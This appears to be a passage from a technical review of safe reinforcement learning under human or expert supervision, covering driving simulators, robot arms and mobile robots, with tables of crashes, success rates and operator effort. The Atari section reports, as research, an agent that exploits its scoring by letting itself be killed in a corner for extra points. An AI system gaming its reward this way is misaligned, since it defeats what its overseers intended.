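where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $K$ is the largest area of the action space that the switch accepts in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K = 1$, this is 120 times the bound for the expert driving alone.

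The proof has a gap for continuous actions such as steering, because it assumes that the agent's probability density never exceeds 1. Suppose the expert takes an unsafe action once in 20,000 steps. With $\eta = 0.05$, the unsafe actions that pass the switch can then cover an area of up to 0.001, which the proof uses as a limit on the agent's failure probability per step. But an agent that chooses only those actions fails at every step.

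### Results with a trained expert

Peng and colleagues gave each method roughly 200,000 steps and repeated each experiment five times. The imitation methods and CQL, a method for learning from recorded data, learned from 250,000 steps of the expert's driving.

| Method | Help from the expert | Test success | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | – | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | Takes over during training | 85% | 0.56 |
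| CQL | Recorded driving | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | Recorded driving and corrections | 66% | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded driving | 57% | 0.13 |
| SAC with a crash penalty | None | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | None | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 43% | 1.03 |
| CPO | None | 21% | 1.71 |

PPO is another standard learning method, and the versions labeled "Lagrangian" have a cost limit. EGPO reached its destination more often than any method without an expert and kept crashes during training close to zero. The expert took over often at first and less often as the agent improved. Peng and colleagues plot both trends as curves but don't give totals.

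The EGPO agent crashed less than half as often as its expert, so an agent can become safer than the policy that supervises it. The behaviour cloning agent crashed even less, partly because it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the EGPO agent.

### What the trained expert cost

Peng and colleagues trained the expert with PPO-Lagrangian in batches of 160,000 steps, doubling the crash cost and adding penalties for dangerous actions. They say training took a long time but give no total. One batch is 80% of the 200,000 steps they report for an EGPO agent.

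In a later experiment, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022, *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*) trained agents without an expert in MetaDrive for a million steps each. SAC with a crash penalty reached 82% test success in that time, so EGPO saves at most about 800,000 steps per agent. The expert's training uses up this saving after five batches.

The expert very likely needed more than that. PPO-Lagrangian, the method behind the expert, reached only 51% in Li and colleagues' million steps, with 11,640 crashes on the way. If the expert took 50 batches, or 8 million steps, the true cost of the first EGPO agent is 8.2 million steps, and ten agents would have to share the expert before guidance broke even with SAC. Even at a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's crash rate, training the expert would cause more than 9,000 crashes, compared with 2,768 for the SAC agent. (Li and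 colleagues trained on 50 scenes instead of 100, so these are rough figures.)

There is also little reason to train an agent for 200,000 steps to reach 85% success when a policy with 86% already exists, except to reduce crashes. The experiment is more useful as a test of the method before it is used with a human expert, who would already know how to drive.

### Human drivers as experts

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO with a human in the loop in a small pilot on a single map. The person watched the agent and took over with a steering wheel when necessary. SAC-Lagrangian ended with slightly higher success than EGPO but took 12 times as many steps.

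Li and colleagues then developed HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), which uses no reward from the environment. When the human takes over, HACO raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers the estimated value of the action the agent would have taken. It also encourages the agent to vary its actions wherever the human lets it drive.

To discourage takeovers, HACO charges the agent a cost of

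$$C = 1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

at the first step of each takeover, where $a_n$ is the agent's action and $a_h$ the human's. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. This helps when the human reacts late. By the time of the takeover, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost would punish the correction. With a fixed cost of 1, the agent learned to stay at its starting point.

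*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). PVP sets the value of the human's action to $+1$ and the value of the rejected action to $-1$. An ordinary learning update, with the reward left out, then spreads these values to earlier states. Half of each training batch comes from human-controlled steps, so that a short but important demonstration, such as how to pull away at the start, doesn't get lost among thousands of the agent's own steps.

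| Setting | Method | Total steps | Human-controlled steps | Crashes in training | Test success | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One map | EGPO, steering wheel | 15,000 | A small part | 6 | 90% | 0.12 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 185,000 | – | 453 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 50 training scenes | HACO, steering wheel | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| | PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
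| | HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| | SAC with a crash penalty | 1,000,000 | – | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | – | 1,840 | 73% | 0.72 |
| | TD3 with a crash penalty | 1,000,000 | – | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |

HACO took about 50 minutes, with the human in control for 28% of the steps. If the human accounts for the whole difference from SAC, each human-controlled step replaced about 117 environment steps. In a simulator, this saving may not justify the human's time, because steps are easy to generate. On a real car, a million steps at HACO's speed would take about 28 hours of driving and include thousands of crashes, so 50 minutes of supervision would be well worth it.

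The human also had to watch the other 72% of the steps. With PVP, a person driving with a gamepad needed about an hour for 37,000 steps. Each participant first practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes, and the counts do not include this practice.

Most of the reduction in crashes comes from the shorter training. HACO had about 1.0 crash per 1,000 steps and SAC had 2.8, so the human cut the crash rate to a little over a third, while the number of steps fell to a thirty-third. PVP had 1.9 crashes per 1,000 steps, slightly more than TD3's 1.7. These are averages over whole runs, and the expert-free agents may well have crashed more often in their first 40,000 steps. The human supervisor was also fallible. A person driving alone with the keyboard crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per 1,000.

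Peng and colleagues prove a bound for PVP that explains why supervision can't prevent all crashes. Let $\kappa$ be the chance per step that the agent does something undesired and the human doesn't intervene, $\epsilon$ the human's own error rate, and $\psi$ the share of steps under human control. The expected rate of undesired actions is then at most $\kappa + \epsilon\psi$. If $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.001 and $\psi$ is 0.37, the bound allows about 55 undesired actions in 40,000 steps, most of them from missed interventions.

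HACO's drop from 83% with a wheel to 14% with a keyboard is hard to explain. Users complained that HACO's random variations made the car swerve, which is why PVP uses a policy without randomness. But when Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from HACO in CARLA, another driving simulator, its success rate fell from 40% to 20%. The keyboard result comes from a single run, so the person or the device may have caused the drop.

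Both methods also needed fewer training steps in other simulators. In CARLA, HACO matched PPO's 35% success rate in an unseen town after 8,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for PPO. In a different CARLA test, PVP reached 73% after 24,000 steps, while PPO and TD3 never completed a route in a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes and 20,000 steps, 1,200 of them under human control. TD3 needed 300,000 steps for similar performance.

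The evidence is narrower than the number of comparisons suggests. The research groups overlap, and the PVP paper repeats most of Li and colleagues' expert-free results, so these count only once. The test scores for CPO in the EGPO and HACO papers are identical to the last digit, although one paper reports about 200,000 training steps on 100 scenes and the other a million on 50. At least one paper probably reused a result from the other setting. Peng and colleagues also report PVP's results from the saved version of the policy that scored highest in testing, which makes the final success rate somewhat higher than it would be on new scenes.

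### When the agent decides to ask

In PVP's keyboard experiment, the human watched 25,400 steps without driving. Some methods reduce this effort by having the agent request help. Ensemble-DAgger, for instance, trains several policy networks and requests help from the expert when their proposed actions differ by more than a fixed amount.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses two situations in MetaDrive to show that disagreement between networks is an unreliable sign of danger. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, the human saw a need to intervene, but the networks agreed too closely to trigger a request for help. Later, they disagreed and triggered a request on a curve that the agent could handle.

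Cai and colleagues' method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns to predict when the expert would intervene. The expert first supervises several episodes in the usual way. AIM uses these episodes to train a network $Q^I(s,a)$ towards $-1$ for the expert's actions and towards $+1$ for any agent action that differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. AIM requests help when $Q^I$ exceeds a threshold and returns control to the agent once the agent's action is similar to the expert's again.

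As the agent improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's, so $Q^I$ falls and the agent requests help less often. A second training term passes high values back to earlier states, so the agent can request help before it makes a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a value of 1 at the mistake becomes about 0.9 ten steps earlier.

Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in both expert control and learning efficiency over Thrifty-DAgger, another method based on disagreement. The experiment used trained policies instead of human experts, so it doesn't measure how much attention a person would save. It also leaves out delays, such as the time a person needs to understand the traffic after doing something else.

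Letting the agent decide when to ask for help weakens the protection during training. If AIM misjudges a state and does not ask, nobody is watching. Peng and colleagues raise this concern in the PVP paper about all methods in which the agent decides when to ask, giving the example of a person sitting in the self-driving car being trained. Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by assuming that the agent can perfectly measure how unfamiliar a state is, but AIM has to learn from limited data when to ask.

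### A guide trained without the task

An expert trained only to stay safe could help with many tasks, which would then share the training it required. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão et al., 2023) presents SaGui ("safe guide"), a method that trains such an expert in a controlled setting where safety violations are acceptable. The guide receives the safety cost but no goal, and it earns reward for the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to travel widely within the cost limit.

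A second policy, the student, then learns the actual task. It controls the robot at the start of each episode. After the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns extra reward for actions that the guide would be likely to take:

$$r'' = r + \beta\,\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s).$$

The weight $\beta$ is the student's current Lagrangian penalty for exceeding the cost limit, so the student imitates the guide closely while its own policy is unsafe and focuses on the task once that policy is safe.

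This allows one unsafe step before anyone intervenes, which is acceptable in Safety Gym but not for a helicopter. Yang and colleagues tested three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with one to eight hazard zones and average cost limits of 5, 8 and 25 per episode. They repeated each experiment ten times.

SaGui and a version of EGPO were the only methods to stay within the limits throughout training. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded them early on, and in the hardest task they never became safe. Training these two methods in advance on the guide's task didn't solve the problem, because the agents changed their behaviour and broke the limit again as soon as they received a new reward.

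Yang and colleagues leave the guide's training out of the evaluation and give no figure for it. They argue that the amount of training per task becomes negligible as more tasks share the guide. If a guide took 5 million steps to train, that would be 500,000 steps per task for ten tasks and 50,000 for a hundred. The method's guarantee applies only if the guide incurs the same safety costs in both settings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the costs differ, the guide may provide no useful safety information.

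### After the expert leaves

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the SaGui student was safe without its guide in all three tasks, but the EGPO agent was not safe without its expert. Yang and colleagues had removed EGPO's limit on takeovers, though, and once the expert took over, it stayed in control until the end of the episode. Peng and colleagues had already found that the EGPO agent fails every test when nothing discourages takeovers. The comparison therefore shows that an agent has to learn to manage without its expert, but not that SaGui is better than EGPO as published.

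The MetaDrive tests are more informative, because the agents had the limit or penalty they were designed for and then drove alone. After about 200,000 training steps each, EGPO crashed about half as often as PPO-Lagrangian and a quarter as often as SAC-Lagrangian. Human guidance saved many training steps, but it didn't produce safer drivers than expert-free agents trained for a million steps. HACO crashed 0.79 times per test episode, close to SAC's 0.73, and PVP crashed 0.90 times, almost twice TD3's 0.47, although PVP reached its destination more often.

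The agents also performed worse than the people who taught them. The human in the HACO experiment crashed 0.16 times per episode, about a fifth as often as the HACO agent did alone. With PVP, crashes probably became more frequent when the human stopped supervising, rising from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 per episode, though some of the increase may come from the new scenes. The 0.6 is an estimate based on PVP's 77 training crashes and episodes of about 300 steps, a length inferred from the keyboard driver's record.

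One likely reason is that a good supervisor intervenes before the agent gets into serious trouble. The agent then has few examples of the states just before a crash, which it must later handle alone. A more permissive supervisor would provide more of these examples but also allow more crashes during training.

### Limits that the expert sets

Guidance can also keep an agent from finding good behaviour that the expert never shows. EGPO's switch rules out any action that the expert rarely takes. If the expert never overtakes, the agent can't try overtaking, even when it would be safe. HACO has no such switch, but people usually slow the car down when they rescue it. Li and colleagues found that their agents drove more cautiously than agents trained without an expert and gave way at junctions more often than necessary.

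The confinement is only partial. HACO's agent drove itself for 72% of the steps and could go wherever the human allowed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a guide that travelled further helped the student learn faster than one that was safe but stayed in a small area. But a student that learned only from the guide's driving never found a policy that was both safe and good at the task. As in most continuous control experiments, it's unclear how much safe behaviour the agents missed.

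A reward from the environment could help the agent learn when to depart from the expert's example, but the results are mixed. Removing the reward lowered EGPO's test success from 85% to 79%. Adding it to PVP lowered test success from 86% to 76%, although crashes during training also fell from 77 to 30. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward didn't match what the human drivers wanted.

When Peng and colleagues gave EGPO weaker experts, saved from earlier in the expert's training and with 60% and 30% test success, the agent incurred more safety cost while learning and earned less reward afterwards. They suspect that a weak expert takes over at confusing moments. The timing of interventions also matters when the expert is a person. HACO reached 83% when the human intervened often and briefly, but only 40% when the human took over less often and for longer.

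PVP assumes that the human always demonstrates the right action. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that bad demonstrations harm learning and suggest adding a simple cost signal so the agent can learn not to copy them. Someone would then have to design that signal, which is the kind of work PVP was meant to avoid.

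## Trials on physical robots

Every step on a physical robot takes real time, and as Sukhija and colleagues point out, a single failure can cause costly damage. Robots therefore learn for minutes or hours, not for the millions of steps common in simulation. Researchers make this possible by providing either a controller that already works or a person who can take over.

### Tuning a working controller

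Without an expert, the robot usually adjusts a few settings of an existing controller, as SafeOpt does with one trial per setting. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), researchers had already used similar algorithms to tune the gait of legged robots and the controller of a snake-like robot, but without requiring safety.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt by tuning an impedance controller on a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. The controller moves the hand as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. Its safe settings can form separate regions, which GoSafeOpt is meant to handle. The researchers found that GoSafeOpt did better than competing model-free methods for safe learning, both in simulation and on the real arm. But GoSafeOpt needs a safe setting to start from, so the arm could already move under control before learning began.

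*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tunes only two parameters, $q$ and $r$, for the impedance controller of a simulated Franka arm. It runs for 200 iterations, starting from one safe setting. The parameter $q$ sets a weight of $10^{q}$ on position errors, and $r$ sets a weight of $10^{r-2}$ on control effort. A standard calculation, the linear quadratic regulator, turns these weights into the controller's stiffness and damping.

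Only the ratio of the weights, $10^{q-r+2}$, matters in this calculation. The two parameters therefore act as one, with the ratio ranging from about 22 to 10,000 and the safe starting point at about 2,500. The algorithm isn't given this information, so it has to search both dimensions. The search is also difficult because the highest rewards lie where the safety margin is small.

Here a setting is safe if the hand's distance to the target shrinks fast enough, so a violation could be a slow approach rather than a collision. If each trial on a real arm took 10 seconds, plus 10 seconds to return to the start, 200 trials would take about 67 minutes.

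### How HIL-SERL learns from takeovers

A robot arm can learn a whole task in about an hour or less with an operator's help. Luo, Xu and colleagues presented HIL-SERL, the method that most later work builds on, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025). HIL-SERL extends SERL, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, by letting an operator take over when the arm gets stuck or moves towards danger.

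HIL-SERL stores data in two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with recordings of the operator performing the task. The replay buffer receives every step of the training run, whoever was in control. HIL-SERL also copies the steps the operator controlled into the demonstration buffer. Each training batch takes half of its data from each buffer (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *BEE*).

Suppose the operator records 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each and later takes over for 3,000 of 10,000 training steps. The demonstration buffer then holds 5,000 steps, and the replay buffer holds all 10,000 training steps. The algorithm draws each takeover step three times as often as a step the robot chose itself. It still learns from the robot's own steps, including failures, so it isn't limited to copying the operator.

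In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their method, AutoSERL, with HIL-SERL, which they ran on six tasks with 20 demonstrations each. They measured how long HIL-SERL took to reach 50 successes in 50 test episodes. They also gave SERL 20 demonstrations and the same training time as AutoSERL, but no takeovers.

| Task | HIL-SERL, minutes to 50/50 | AutoSERL, minutes to 50/50 | SERL, successes out of 50 |
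|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 48 | 33 | 0 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 60 | 25 | 6 |
| Hanging a spoon | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Demonstrations alone were not enough for SERL to learn these tasks in the time available. But the tasks were easier than they sound, because the objects started in the same positions in every episode.

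The operator's workload varies widely between experiments. With HIL-SERL, the operator controlled an average of 34% of training steps across the five tasks in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), and 54% across the five in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). These are averages over whole training runs, so they don't show how quickly the need for help falls as the robot improves.

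### Mobile robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with PVP4Real, a version of PVP for physical robots. Like PVP, it learns from human takeovers without a reward, but it also trains the policy directly to imitate the human's actions.

Each robot acted five times a second for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes, while a person watched, holding a joystick. Hardware and computation overhead brought the training time to as much as 15 minutes. The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 2.5 metres wide using camera and depth images. Both robots also learned to follow a person from about four metres away, using a ready-made program that located the person in the camera image.

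The baseline was behaviour cloning with about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: pass a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, delivery robot: sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
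| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

Nobody demonstrated the sharp turn during training. A robot trained on recorded demonstrations had rarely seen the person leave the camera's view and couldn't recover when it happened. When an operator could take over during training, the robot made mistakes like this itself and the operator showed it how to correct them. PVP4Real also needed less human driving than the baseline, because the operator drove for only some of the 2,000 steps.

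After training, the delivery robot failed to pass a fixed obstacle in three of 20 trials because it hit something or got stuck. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 38%. Peng and colleagues don't report how many collisions occurred during training, so the trials don't show how well the operator prevented them.

### Takeovers from a single demonstration

Operators who watch a robot continuously get tired and react less consistently, so in 2026 several groups tried to automate the takeovers. AutoSERL replaces the operator with simple geometric rules based on one demonstration.

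AutoSERL slides a window along the demonstrated path, one point per time step. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, a motion planner moves the hand to within 5 millimetres of it. This stops the arm from straying off the path or hovering in one place. If the arm makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, AutoSERL returns it to a safe point on the path and replays the next part of the demonstration. In the experiments with fixed starting positions, AutoSERL switches off all help after the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

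A person still has to record the demonstration, mark two recovery points on it, and label which episodes succeeded. AutoSERL was at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, so on these tasks the rules seem to replace the operator's takeovers well. The robot also learned to insert the plug in 54 steps after a deliberately inefficient demonstration that took 99.

The ablation tests show that automatic help can also reduce performance. When Liu and colleagues removed the recovery rule but kept the sliding window, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, because the window could guide the arm into positions where it got stuck. When they kept the help on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined, because the policy came to depend on the corrections.

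AutoSERL assumes that the arm already holds an object and has to bring it to a single target. When Lin and colleagues tried it on tasks that include grasping, the gripper sometimes closed without gripping the ring, and AutoSERL then guided the empty gripper along the rest of the path. It succeeded in 53% of test episodes on the ring task, and a human still had to control 17% of the training steps. For towel folding, a human had to control 34% of the training steps.

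### Learned recovery

UniIntervene learns from recorded data when the robot needs help. It looks for a lack of progress, which its developers consider a larger cost in human time than outright danger. A network estimates how close the robot is to completing the task, with a value $V_t$ that rises from 0 to 1 in a successful episode. UniIntervene then calculates a risk from the last eight steps:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - (V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big).$$

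With the published threshold, UniIntervene takes over once the predicted risk reaches zero. The risk is positive when recent progress is slower than 0.005 per step. A 95-step episode averages about 0.011 per step, so the robot can slow to about half its usual speed before UniIntervene intervenes. UniIntervene then searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation and steers the arm towards a better state that the robot reached later in that earlier episode.

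On five tasks, Deng and colleagues reduced the human's share of training steps to 14.6%, from 34.3% with HIL-SERL. Test success rose from 81% to 88%, but each task had only 20 test episodes, so the difference is seven episodes out of 100.

This help takes a lot of preparation. UniIntervene uses several pre-trained vision and language models, and its progress estimate comes from recorded successes and failures. For the task of inserting a memory module, Deng and colleagues selected 120 recovery targets from 40,742 candidate segments. If each segment began at a different step and the arm acted ten times a second, the recordings covered more than an hour of robot time. The intervention rate doesn't include the human effort of collecting them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may be less reliable for failures that UniIntervene's memory doesn't cover, and that rare or unsafe failures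 still require a person.

UniIntervene++ learns during the training run which kind of help to use. At each decision, it chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program called CodePolicy. CodePolicy combines basic movements, such as opening the gripper, based on the estimated positions of the objects. Each use of assistance slightly reduces UniIntervene++'s reward, which discourages it from taking control unnecessarily.

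It also reserves periods in which the robot must act without automated help. These periods get longer after the robot keeps up with the demonstration and stays close to its path in several of them, and shorter if it strays too far or a safety stop interrupts it. Without them, a reliable program could keep control and the policy would get little practice.

On a task of picking up a ring and placing it elsewhere, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate when acting alone rose from 0% to 88%. This is the clearest record in these trials of a robot needing less help as it learns.

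The human controlled 0.77% of the training steps on average over five tasks. The ring task took the longest, at 82,000 steps or 131 minutes, and the human controlled 0.3% of it, or about 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the human would have controlled the arm for about 51 minutes of a run of the same length. Someone still has to be ready to stop the robot, so the time spent watching may be the same.

UniIntervene++ reduces the human's share mainly by giving control to programs, which together with the human accounted for 56% of the steps. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy on the ring and towel tasks, the robot never succeeded at either. The 0.77% doesn't include any work that went into preparing CodePolicy for each task, and it isn't clear how much of the human effort this work replaces.

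### Corrections to a pre-trained model

BEE also uses a human operator but is designed to learn more from each correction. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned this model on demonstrations of each task and then left it unchanged. A small second network learns to adjust the movements the model outputs.

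The operator's corrections serve as limits on this second network, and not as actions to copy. BEE predicts the average correction for each joint and how much corrections vary. It then requires the robot's action $a$ to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le 0.3,$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the predicted corrected action in dimension $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the predicted spread of the corrections, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. In the phone-charging task, corrections varied about three times as much for one joint as for another. The same deviation therefore counts only a ninth as much for the more variable joint, where the robot has more freedom to look for something better.

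Zhao and colleagues gave each real task a budget of 90 episodes, about 20 of which supplied human corrections in advance.

| Task | Success before BEE | Success after BEE | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack package | 0% | 85% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 90% | 65.3% |

The operator had to monitor every episode and controlled the robot for nearly two thirds of the cloth task. The preparation probably took longer than the episodes themselves. Fine-tuning required 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, or 1.7 to 15 hours of human control at 30 to 60 seconds each. If the episodes were as long as the demonstrations, all 90 would take at most about 90 minutes.

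### Comparing the trials

| Method | Robot time per task | Prepared in advance | Human control during training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, in the trials of Liu and colleagues | 6–70 minutes | 20 demonstrations | Takeovers as needed | 100% |
| PVP4Real | 7 minutes, plus overhead | A person detector for the following task | Takeovers as needed | 80–100% |
| AutoSERL | 8–45 minutes | 1 demonstration, 2 recovery points | None, but a person labels successes | 100% |
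| UniIntervene | Not stated | Pre-trained models, recorded episodes | 14.6% of steps | 88% |
| UniIntervene++ | 29–131 minutes | Demonstrations, a program for the task | 0.77% of steps | 90% |
| BEE | 90 episodes | Pre-trained model, 200–900 demonstrations | 12–65% of steps | 85–100% |

The rows describe different tasks, so a shorter time doesn't mean a better method. HIL-SERL's success depended heavily on the task. It reached 100% success in Liu and colleagues' trials, where the hand started 10 to 20 centimetres from its target. On the snack task, which takes half a minute or more, Zhao and colleagues found that HIL-SERL never succeeded within the 90 episodes, although the operator was in control for over 90% of the steps. They attribute this to HIL-SERL training its policy from scratch, while BEE starts with a model already trained on hundreds of demonstrations.

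Intervention rates also depend on the operator. The UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ papers come from the same research group and use the same type of arm and control device. On the whiteboard-wiping task, the human's share with HIL-SERL is 31% in one paper and 63% in the other. The human's share with UniIntervene is 10.9% in both, so Lin and colleagues may have reused the earlier result while measuring HIL-SERL again. If the operator intervened more readily in the new runs, the comparison exaggerates how much human effort UniIntervene saves.

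A low intervention rate isn't always a good sign either. Zhao and colleagues also trained the phone-charging robot with DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections. The operator controlled 7.8% of the steps, less than with BEE, but the success rate was also lower, at 63% rather than 90%.

The gap between the trials with and without an expert is even wider. GoSafeOpt adjusts a few settings of a controller that can already move the arm. AutoSERL trains a neural network, in which a single layer connecting 256 units to 256 others has 65,536 weights. If both take an hour, AutoSERL's expert-guided robot has learned far more behaviour, but without GoSafeOpt's proven limit on failures. A fair comparison would have both methods learn the same task on the same arm from the same starting controller, but none of these trials did this.

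Violations are even harder to compare. The papers on expert-guided robots report success rates, and most also report the share of steps the human controlled, but they don't count collisions or damage during training. The number of takeovers can't replace this count, because an operator may take over when the arm is hovering harmlessly or react too late to prevent a collision.

These papers also don't measure whether the robot enlarges a safe set. In AutoSERL's USB task, the hand may move only 3 centimetres to either side of its starting position, 16 centimetres down and 1 centimetre up, and turn only about half a degree in each direction. These limits confine exploration to a box of about 0.6 litres. The designers choose the box, and the robot learns the task without extending it.

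UniIntervene++ comes closest to gradually expanding a set of states that the data show to be safe, but it only lengthens the periods in which the robot acts without automated help. These periods grow as the robot shows that it can stay near a path a person has already demonstrated. Staying near that path gives no evidence about the safety of states farther away.

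## Studies of the people who supervise

Most trials with human operators measure expert effort as the share of steps the operator controlled. This leaves out time spent watching and doesn't measure the quality of the corrections. A few studies measured one of these, mostly in simulation and with ten or fewer supervisors.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gave an early estimate of how much human supervision a model-free agent needs. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle in Pong too close to the bottom of the screen. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The supervisors were two members of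 the research team.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without a single catastrophe, while an agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, was harder. The blocking network reduced deaths 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still meant about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

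Human labelling mistakes contributed to the deaths in Road Runner. An early version of the network worked well for the first 16 million frames of play. The agent then learned to let its pursuer kill it in the top right corner of the screen, which earned extra points because the agent got to repeat part of the level. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the set of 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the network. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

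They calculate the watching time $C$ as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the network needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the network needed 120 examples, and one frame in 166 was a catastrophe. This comes to about 4.4 hours, nearly all of it spent looking at safe frames.

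Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. At that rate, a person would have to watch nonstop for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. As an agent gets safer, its supervisor therefore has to watch much longer to see each example of danger.

Saunders and colleagues estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, would require at least a year of human supervision, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms. At the 0.8 seconds per frame of the Pong experiment, supervision would take two and a half years. They conclude that their method would not scale to such games.

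### Six minutes or sixty

Suppose an expert watches a robot learn for 60 minutes and controls it for 6 of them. The expert effort is 6 minutes if only control counts, but 60 if watching counts too.

Now suppose another robot needs 12 minutes of control but calls the person when it needs help, so nobody has to watch it. It takes twice as much control time as the watched robot but only a fifth as much total time. If the robot calls 24 times and the person needs half a minute each time to work out what is happening, the total rises to 24 minutes. Whether one method needs less expert effort than another may therefore depend on whether effort is measured by control time or total time.

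Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include interruptions in their definition of the burden on a supervisor:

$$B = C\,(L + I).$$

Here $C$ is the number of times the person takes control, $L$ the time lost in switching, and $I$ the average length of an intervention. In the example, $24 \times (0.5 + 0.5)$ gives 24 minutes.

With ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor sets a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of steps. The robot asks for help when a state is unfamiliar, measured by disagreement among five policy networks, or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. It sets a threshold for each condition so that about 1% of the states it has visited so far cross it. Because there are two thresholds, the total can be twice the budget. In one experiment, unfamiliar states triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and low chances of success in another 0.79%.

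Such a limit on how often a robot asks for help suits a busy supervisor but is less suitable for a dangerous task. If 3% of states are dangerous, a robot that asks in only 1% or 2% of all states will miss some of the dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues argue that when safety is at stake, a rule for when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

In a user study with ten participants, Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger, in which the person watches continuously and decides when to take over. Each participant supervised three simulated robot arms that each had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. With ThriftyDAgger, participants played a memory card game until a robot signaled for help. Each session lasted 350 steps.

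| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Steps controlling a robot | 198 | 179 |
| Steps free for the card game | 0 | 171 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger reduced control time by only 9% but cut the time participants had to attend to the robots by 49%, from 350 steps to 179. Participants also reported less mental load and frustration on a standard questionnaire, even though they had a second task. Hoque and colleagues suspect that people struggle to monitor several robots at once.

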